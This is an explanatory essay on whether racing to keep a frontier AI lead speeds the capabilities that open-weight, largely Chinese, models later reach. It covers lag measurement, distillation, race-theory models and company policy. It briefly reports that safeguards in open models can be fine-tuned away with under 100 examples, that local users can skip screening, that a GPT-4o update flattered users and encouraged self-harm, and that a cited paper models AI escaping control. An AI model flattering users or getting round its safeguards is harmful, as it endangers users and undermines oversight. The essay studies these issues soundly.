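# Does racing to stay ahead raise the level that open AI models later reach?

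## Frontier models, open-weight models and what a lead is

Some developers and governments hold that artificial intelligence (AI) will be safer if careful developers stay ahead of less careful ones. In practice this usually means that American companies, which mostly keep their best models on their own servers, should stay ahead of Chinese companies and of models that anyone can download. The ratchet objection to this racing is that followers reach each new level within months, so every push to keep the lead permanently raises the capability that later becomes free to all. Judging this objection requires knowing roughly how companies build these models, what happens when they publish one, and what a "lead" measures.

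### How developers build a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. An automated process called training sets these numbers in two main stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers collect an enormous body of text, often with images and sound, and have the network repeatedly predict the next piece of it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but makes a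 poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Part of it is fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human raters can score the attempts, and in mathematics and programming a computer can do it by checking the answer or running the code. According to the same review, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Before that, most came from making models bigger and training them on more data.

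All this takes chips, data, methods and skilled people, and the review puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. These inputs can partly replace one another. In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Moonshot's claim that its own architecture and training methods had raised its computing efficiency by 250 percent. Taken literally, this means each chip did the work of three and a half. The claim is the company's own, but it shows why researchers count effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, as well as chips. A follower, unlike the leader, can also train on the outputs of a better model built by someone else, which is called distillation.

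### What it means to release the weights

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. A model is closed if the developer keeps this file on its own servers and lets customers send requests, and open-weight if the developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and modify the model without being able to rebuild it.

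Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points to a practical reason for doing so. Three days after the launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company had stopped taking new subscribers. With the weights public, other firms can run the model on their own machines, so it can reach many more users than Moonshot could serve itself. Researchers can also study how the model works internally, hospitals or banks can run it without sending data to anyone, and small teams can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect.

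Kimi K3 is easy to copy. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it is harder, because just holding it in memory takes about ten of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, at the 288 gigabytes per chip listed in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse of the very largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups. That is probably right for now, although renting the chips costs far less than buying them.

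A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people keep the copies they already have. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. Their framework comes partly from Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own flagship weights, so the point is not just a criticism from competitors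 of open models.

The other difficulty is that open-weight models are harder to safeguard. A closed developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, uses separate programs to screen inputs and outputs, and has staff watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads a model can choose not to run the screening programs, and the developer has no account to watch. The trained refusals remain, but they are stored in the weights, which the user can change by fine-tuning the model on examples of the forbidden behaviour. Developers have designed training methods to resist this, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse those too, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

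Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data seems to hold up better than adding defences afterwards, because the model then has little to recover. The 2026 review cites a finding that this resists malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively. But Casper and colleagues report mixed results: filtering sharply cut a model's knowledge of biological threats in some experiments and failed in another, on gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence require closely related skills. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so tedious. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, even weak safeguards help prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misusers.

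A closed developer can give users different levels of access to the same model. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence or biomedical research have to apply for it. No developer can maintain that distinction after publishing the weights. A model stays closed only if nobody steals its weights, but the 2026 review identified no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025.

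### Open and Chinese are different categories

Open models and Chinese models are distinct categories that overlap a good deal, though much of the public debate treats them as the same thing. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from China, but companies in both China and the United States publish some models and withhold others.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Gemma 4 (Google), Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) |
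| China | Qwen4-Max Preview (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |

In August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top series. But three months later it released the successor by subscription only and disclosed no plan to open it, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. Companies outside China also release open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country, according to figures quoted by Xinhua.

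The distinction matters for policy because a rule against publishing weights would not slow the development of closed Chinese models, and American and French open models would remain available if China stopped publishing its own.

### Leaders, followers and the two kinds of lag

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A leader sets the frontier, and a follower reaches the same levels later. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points. Tom's Hardware reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between it and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47. The main Chinese followers are Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Rankings depend on the test. PYMNTS reported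 earlier that month that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

Those 18 points are a capability gap, the difference between leader and follower on the same date. A lag is a length of time, and it can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level, while the forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

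To illustrate the difference, suppose a leader scores 150 in January and gains two points a month, reaching 162 in July. A follower scores 154 in July and gains one point a month.

- The capability gap in July is 162 − 154 = 8 points.
- The leader passed 154 in March, so the backward-looking lag is 4 months.
- The follower will reach 162 the following March, so the forward-looking lag is 8 months.

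At steady speeds, the gap equals the backward-looking lag times the leader's speed (4 × 2), and also the forward-looking lag times the follower's speed (8 × 1). The two lags are equal only when both developers move at the same pace. If the leader suddenly jumped twenty points in August, the gap and the forward-looking lag would become much larger, but the backward-looking lag would barely change, because it measures only the time since the leader passed the follower's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking, since calculating the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

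Looking back and looking forward can give very different estimates of a lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the American frontier looking back. Looking forward, the trend implied that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about eleven months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The forward figure is shaky because it relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview, and the 90 percent band around the trend runs from about nine months to fourteen.

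Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles. The ECI uses a statistical model to place every benchmark's difficulty and every AI model's capability on one scale, so it doesn't treat an easy test like a hard one, as a plain average would. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and a second number for each benchmark describes how steeply scores rise around that point. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities that best predict all the observed scores together, so the ECI can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed closed ones on the ECI by four months on average, or 8 points, in the first months of 2026. On Epoch AI's separate cyber index, the gap was six to seven months in October.

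Every estimate of the lag also depends on whether the frontier means the best released model or the best one in existence, because developers use their models internally before release. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version. Counting from February would add six weeks to the lag of a follower's released model. Followers also use their own models internally before release, and outsiders rarely know for how long.

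### Why a lead might make AI safer

The main argument for a lead is that it provides time. While no one else can match its newest model, a leader can test it for longer before release, or hold it back if the tests go badly. It can also give defenders the model first. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who had that ability some months earlier could use it to find and fix the holes. Governments also need time, because capabilities change faster than anyone can gather evidence about their effects, and rules written without evidence may do harm.

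Some defences are slow to build whatever the AI companies do. The 2026 review lists screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of vaccines and offline backups for computer systems, among others. It also finds little evidence on how well most of these measures work against harms from AI, so it is hard to say how much an extra month of lead would improve safety.

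## The objection that racing raises what everyone later gets

People who want the United States to race think every month of lead is worth defending. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from December 2026, quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". People who raise the ratchet objection can accept that a lead has some value, but they object that the effort to keep it raises the level that everyone else's models later reach. In the podcast's words, whatever worries you about the best American AI today, "expect it from China about six months later".

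### The argument step by step

The objection needs five premises:

1. A leader can keep its lead only by advancing the frontier.
2. Followers reach each new level after a short lag.
3. They get there sooner than they would have if the leader had not gone first.
4. Followers publish the weights of some of these models, and nobody can recall them.
5. The harm AI can do depends at least partly on the highest level available to everyone, and not only on how far ahead the careful developers are.

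It follows that a developer who races for the sake of safety makes the freely available models of the near future more dangerous.

Critics of racing often leave out the premise that going first helps followers reach the same level sooner, but their argument fails without it. If Chinese developers would reach a level on the same date whatever American companies did, racing would not raise the level of the models later released for free.

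Most of the later disputes are about one of these premises. Measurements of the lag help show whether it is short and stays short. Evidence about homegrown progress, distillation and researchers who change jobs bears on whether followers need someone to go first. So does the history of the nuclear arms race, in which each side justified its programme by the other's. Supporters of chip controls and secrecy hope these measures would let a leader advance without advancing its followers too. People who think safety comes from the lead itself reject the premise about the level available to everyone. Others accept all five premises but still favour racing, because they think slowing the leaders would put less careful developers in front, which would be worse.

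### Earlier critics of staying ahead

The argument is older than the 2026 debate. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked supporters of an American race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) what they would do after winning. Gwern argued that a win would show other countries that AGI is possible and reveal much of how to build it, and that they could then "borrow/steal/imitate" the first one. Gwern expected the winner's advantage to last a year, or two at most.

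Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted Gwern's fuller version of the objection, in which China would let the Americans spend the money and then "scoop up the results". This account came second-hand from the physicist Steve Hsu, and commenters on the post corrected it: Hsu's position was that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. That weakens one part of Gwern's case, since a country that is already trying to reach the frontier doesn't need an American race to provoke it.

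Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacked the related idea that countries should drop safety rules to win. The plan only makes sense if moving faster for a while produces a lasting lead, and Abiri thought the evidence suggested it doesn't. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He argued that countries that race this way accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits". His figures are now old, and by November 2026 Tom's Hardware was reporting that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months.

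Arbel and Tokson (2026) came closest to the ratchet objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, where they wrote that racing ahead "often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind". Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, which had been the most important question. Competitors then knew where to put their effort, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

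R1 was not quite o1's equal, however. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points on a composite of tests. They found that DeepSeek closed this gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, so catching up took eight and a half months. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public services and departing staff, while those industries depend on factories and manufacturing know-how.

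Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also call a race to superintelligence self-defeating, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the systems, and would undermine liberal democracy. Unlike the ratchet objection, their argument could be true even if no follower ever copied anything. The ratchet objection also does not depend on the race leading to war.

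### A water-skier and a cyclist

An October 2026 article in the Hindustan Times illustrates the premise about going first by comparing Chinese developers to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, with distillation as the rope. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. According to the article, "If America speeds up, so might China", and if America slowed down, Chinese laboratories would too.

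Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models, because doing so could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever produce a model that surpassed the leaders. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which is what one would expect if distillation helps followers keep up with the leaders.

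In December the newsletter ChinaTalk compared followers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, meets less wind and "can keep pace while spending far less energy", which cyclists call drafting. The newsletter preferred this word because distillation is only one way a follower saves effort. Followers can also adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, read their blog posts, or steal their secrets. They can also wait. Leaders pay a premium for new datasets and for practice tasks with automatic scoring, which sellers often offer far more cheaply some months later. An otherwise identical laboratory that waited and paid a tenth of the price would get the same training and have money left over. ChinaTalk's author estimates that Chinese developers trail by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not draft.

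The water-skier comparison implies that all of the followers' progress comes from the leader, because a water-skier has no engine and stops when the boat stops. A drafting cyclist can also pedal, and can pass the leader if the leader slows enough, so that comparison leaves room for homegrown progress. The cyclist comparison seems closer to the truth, since even the Hindustan Times article says that much of China's progress is homegrown.

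This objection is a problem for supporters of racing. *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, pointed out that the same people sometimes say both that China will overtake America if America slows down and that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If the second claim were largely true, slowing only American models might slow progress everywhere, although the post admits that this is speculation without much evidence.

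But the ratchet objection has a similar problem, because it is weaker when followers depend entirely on the leader or hardly at all. If followers could advance only by building on the leader's work, they could at most catch up with a leader that stopped, so it wouldn't need to race to avoid losing first place. If they could advance quickly on their own, the leader would need to race, but its racing would do little to speed them up. The objection is strongest between these extremes, when followers could eventually pass a leader that stopped but advance much faster behind one that keeps going.

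### Three things that racing could do

Critics of racing make at least three different claims about its effect, and these need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that racing brings open models to the same level earlier. Suppose they would reach some dangerous skill in 2030 if the leaders took their time, and in 2028 if the leaders hurried. The world would be exposed for two more years and have two fewer to prepare, but after 2030 it would be roughly where it would have been anyway. Calling this a "ratchet" slightly exaggerates, since racing changes only the date. Arbel and Tokson's history supports the claim, and they write, "The faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will develop comparable systems". The o1 episode also fits, because researchers had long speculated that letting models compute for longer would unlock new abilities, so somebody would presumably have tried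 it before long.

A much bigger claim is that racing makes a level available that would otherwise never come. That would be true only if the leaders stopped below that level and the followers were unable or unwilling to go past them. This could happen for a while if a training run cost so many billions that nobody would pay for it until someone else had shown that it worked. But costs fall, and according to figures Abiri cites, matching GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. Others will probably be able to afford a level that only the richest companies can afford now, so preventing it forever would seem to require a lasting international limit, and not just leaders who slow down.

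Racing could also leave less time to prepare for each level. Suppose the frontier crosses a new danger threshold every 12 months, open models follow six months later, and defenders need six months of work for each threshold. Defenders finish just in time and have six months to spare before the frontier crosses the next one. Now suppose the thresholds come every four months, with the same lag, and defenders can only work on one at a time. Their work piles up, so they are two months late for the second threshold, four months late for the third and six months late for the fourth.

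*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds the same idea into an economic model. The paper is about AI escaping its developers' control rather than the misuse of open models, but the trade-off is similar. In the model, safety knowledge grows with calendar time. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower progress therefore lets people reach each level knowing more, but they also spend more months there. If researchers learned nothing in that time, slowing down would only add exposure. This version of the objection therefore depends on defenders using the extra time well.

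### What pushes the leaders forward

All of this assumes that the leading developers advance the frontier because they want to stay ahead of open or Chinese models. They might instead be competing with each other.

There is some evidence that free models put pressure on the leading companies. In July 2026 Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described Anthropic and OpenAI as having to sprint to stay a few steps ahead of laboratories that give their models away. In one set of tests, the average task cost $2.75 to run with Anthropic's Fable and $0.95 with Kimi K3, which was only slightly less capable. The economics are less clear on whether a free rival forces a company to build something better.

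If a customer values a closed model at $10 a day and the best free model at $6, the company can charge at most the difference, $4. If it builds an upgrade worth $14, it can charge $8, so upgrading adds $4 a day. If the free model then improves until it is worth $12, the old closed model earns nothing and the upgrade earns $2, so upgrading adds only $2. If the free model improves only to $8, upgrading still adds $4. In this simple setting, better open models either weaken the incentive to advance or leave it unchanged.

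Real companies may not behave like this. A company with debts and a payroll cannot accept earning nothing, so it may build the upgrade even at a poor return. Governments don't base their policy on what customers will pay. A good open model could persuade a government that had given up on AI to rejoin the race, because its researchers could now learn from the model.

The example also includes only one closed company. When there are several, each can charge only for its model's advantage over the next-best one, whoever makes it. The closest rivals to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were American, so a customer who wanted the best model would have compared it with another closed American model. Open models competed mainly for cheaper work, where American companies responded by lowering prices. The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* reported in August that OpenAI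 would cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80 and 20 percent, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise. Lower prices don't raise the frontier, and they leave less money to develop the next model.

Gan uses a model to work out how strong rivalry between laboratories would have to be to explain fast development. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 0.083, but no company takes it. Impatience and each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others together explain only 0.0075 of that 0.083, so competition for the commercial prize has to explain the rest. This is not evidence about real companies,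 because Gan chose the strength of the competition to make the model produce the assumed speed.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that publication also helps foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Today's laboratories are even further from this ideal, because mostly the followers publish, while the leaders keep their best models closed.

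Openness may even speed up the leaders without threatening them, because they can use what others publish. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress (2026)* found about 2.3 times as many record-setting results when participants could see the best current solutions as in equally long periods when they could not. Open AI models presumably help the leaders less than that, because most are below the frontier, but they do help somewhat. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that after DeepSeek released R1, Meta set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

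The historical record suggests that the American companies were racing mainly against each other. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI faced no close open competitor at the time. Cloutier and colleagues call Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in mid-2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, and it scored 39.9 on their composite, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

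They also measured how often leading models came out:

| Period | Average time between releases |
| --- | --- |
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | 213 days |
| Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | 120 days |
| Agents that carry out long tasks, from 2025 | 51 days |

Cloutier and colleagues connect the last figure with the duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the time open models needed to catch up also roughly halved from each period to the next, so we can't tell from the intervals alone whether the leaders were trying to stay ahead of each other or of the followers. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. Two companies taking turns will produce shorter intervals than one company working at the same speed, and some releases add little capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were mainly attempts to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

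In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, human participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and those who were behind chose the unsafe kind more often than those who were ahead. This is only slight evidence about companies, but if they behave at all similarly, the strongest pressure comes from a rival that has just taken the lead. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that rival has usually been another American company.

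Fear of China has a clearer effect on politics. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Sacks cited it as evidence that America must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the industry "must slow the pace". International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay. Trump responded to such proposals by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*.

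So staying ahead probably does require advancing, but the wish to stay ahead of open models explains only part of why the frontier advances. If the United States stopped trying to beat China, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other. A shared limit on speed could restrain them both, but the fear of falling behind China is the main argument against adopting one.

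## The reply that slowing the leaders helps less cautious developers

Many supporters of racing accept that followers learn from leaders, but reply that somebody will set the frontier regardless. They argue that if the careful developers slow down, developers with weaker safeguards, or ones that answer to an authoritarian government, will take the lead. The free models of 2029 might then be a little less capable, but less careful developers would control the most powerful systems in the world.

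### The case for holding the lead

The fullest statement of this reply is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay from May that compares two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so a capability that appears in America that year doesn't reach China until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts its models to work faster in its economy, army and hacking units, and America's small lead gives it no security advantage.

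Anthropic prefers the first future partly for political reasons. Governments that spy on and repress their citizens have always needed many people to do the work, and capable AI could replace most of them. Anthropic also thinks an army could field a new AI capability within weeks, so it matters who gets it first. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

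As it happened, defenders had it first. With access to Mythos Preview, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, almost 20 times its 2025 monthly average. This is good evidence that a frontier model can help build defences, although the figure measures bugs fixed, not attacks prevented, and comes from the company that makes the model. Epoch AI also found in October that an open Chinese model could turn Firefox fixes into attacks before users received the update, so fixing more bugs helps only if updates arrive quickly. Still, many of those bugs had presumably been in the browser for years, and it is better that the Firefox team found them in April than left them for an attacker to find in October.

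A wide lead should also make it easier to be careful. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. This is less obvious, because a country that is far behind may want the leader's help but has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it behind.

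Anthropic's last reason is that a lead may compound. More chips allow more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and AI models increasingly help to develop their successors. If so, losing a month of lead today could mean losing several months later. This would strengthen David Sacks's claim that every month counts. He estimates the lead at six to nine months, so each month is already 11 to 17 percent of it.

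Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, applies similar reasoning to single companies. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

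### Staying ahead and stopping the copying

Anthropic's essay combines two aims, staying ahead and stopping followers from copying. A government could pursue either without the other.

The 12-to-24-month lead depends heavily on the second aim. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to the talent of Chinese researchers, their evasion of chip controls and their large-scale distillation of American models, and it thinks a long lead is possible if governments stop the evasion and distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without drafting, the Chinese lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months. 80,000 Hours reports that computing power alone would predict a lag of about 13 months. So stopping the copying might be enough to reach the lower end of Anthropic's range even if American developers went no faster. A 24-month lead would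 need something more, such as a much bigger advantage in chips.

Without the second aim, the reply looks much weaker. In Anthropic's bad scenario, America is still a few months ahead, and when Anthropic wrote the essay, it estimated the actual lead as "at least several months". So by Anthropic's account, a lead of roughly the present size does not give democracies the time they need. People who want America to race while followers go on copying are defending something close to the scenario that Anthropic warns against. They also accept the main premise of the ratchet objection, that going first helps followers reach the same level sooner. They can still argue that slowing down would be worse, but they have to count the more capable free models as a downside of racing.

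Some prominent supporters of racing have been in this position. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks, while at the White House, pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that China was "nanoseconds behind" and proposed selling it more Nvidia chips so that Chinese developers would keep using American technology. Those sales might preserve American influence over Chinese developers, but they would do little to lengthen the American lead.

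It is also possible to stop the copying without racing. None of the three policies that Anthropic recommends in *2028* requires American developers to advance faster:

- Governments should close the loopholes that let Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy equipment for making them.
- They should punish distillation and help American companies detect it.
- They should promote exports of American chips and models.

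The first two policies would lengthen the lead by holding followers back. The third might work slightly against the second, since more foreign customers would mean more accounts that someone could use to distil a model. A government could adopt these policies and slow its own developers at the same time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports both slower progress and chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". American policy has moved in Anthropic's direction, at least on chips. The Hindustan Times expected new rules to hurt Chinese developers over the next year (*America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

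If followers could copy nothing, the ratchet objection would fail, because the leader's progress would no longer speed them up. But Anthropic's proposals cover only chips and access to models. Researchers would still change jobs and talk to each other, and a leader that releases a model cannot hide that its approach worked, which was the main thing competitors learned from OpenAI's o1. Measures against China also would not affect American and French developers of open models.

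### A model in which the margin buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim that a wide lead makes developers more careful. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

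A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, that the best team is ahead of the second by a margin *Δ*, and that it chooses a safety level *s*. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, so it has two options:

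- If it cuts its precautions and wins, it can expect about *s* − *Δ*.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.

The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*. This is the most careful the leader can be without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake. If the margin is at least as big as the enmity, the leader can take complete precautions.

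With an enmity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the margin to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent, as supporters of a long lead would hope.

Adding teams can raise the chance of disaster because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities run from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average gap between the top two is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against many others. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. AI companies are probably closest to the case where every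 team knows every team's capability, since they publish their test scores and can try each other's products.

The margin in this model is between the first team and the second, whatever country they come from. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's closest rivals in late November 2026 were American. A longer lead over China therefore wouldn't widen the margin between Anthropic and OpenAI, though it could still help by taking some teams out of contention or by limiting the race to companies that distrust each other less.

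Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out copying. It draws each team's capability independently, so one team's progress never helps another. The race ends when a team builds the first AI, so nothing the losers build or give away afterwards affects the outcome. They use "ratchet effect" to mean that teams keep cutting their precautions in response to each other, not that the freely available level of capability keeps rising.

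A small extension of their model shows the effect of copying. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader then raises its capability by 0.2, and the follower copies some share of the gain.

| Share of the gain copied | Leader | Follower | Margin | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
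| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Half | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| All | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the follower copies everything, the leader's effort adds no safety, and both teams end up with more capable systems. In the model, a capable system is no more dangerous than a weak one built with the same care. If it is more dangerous in reality, racing with complete copying is worse than not advancing at all.

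### Whether leaders have spent their leads on safety

In the model, a leader with a wide margin automatically takes more precautions. Real developers might use the extra time for testing and defence, or to build the next model.

Anthropic has sometimes held back its own models. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In late November it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A critic, thezvi, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

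Both measures restricted who could use a model, which is different from slowing its development. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's hurried release of ChatGPT in 2022 is at least one clear case of the opposite behaviour.

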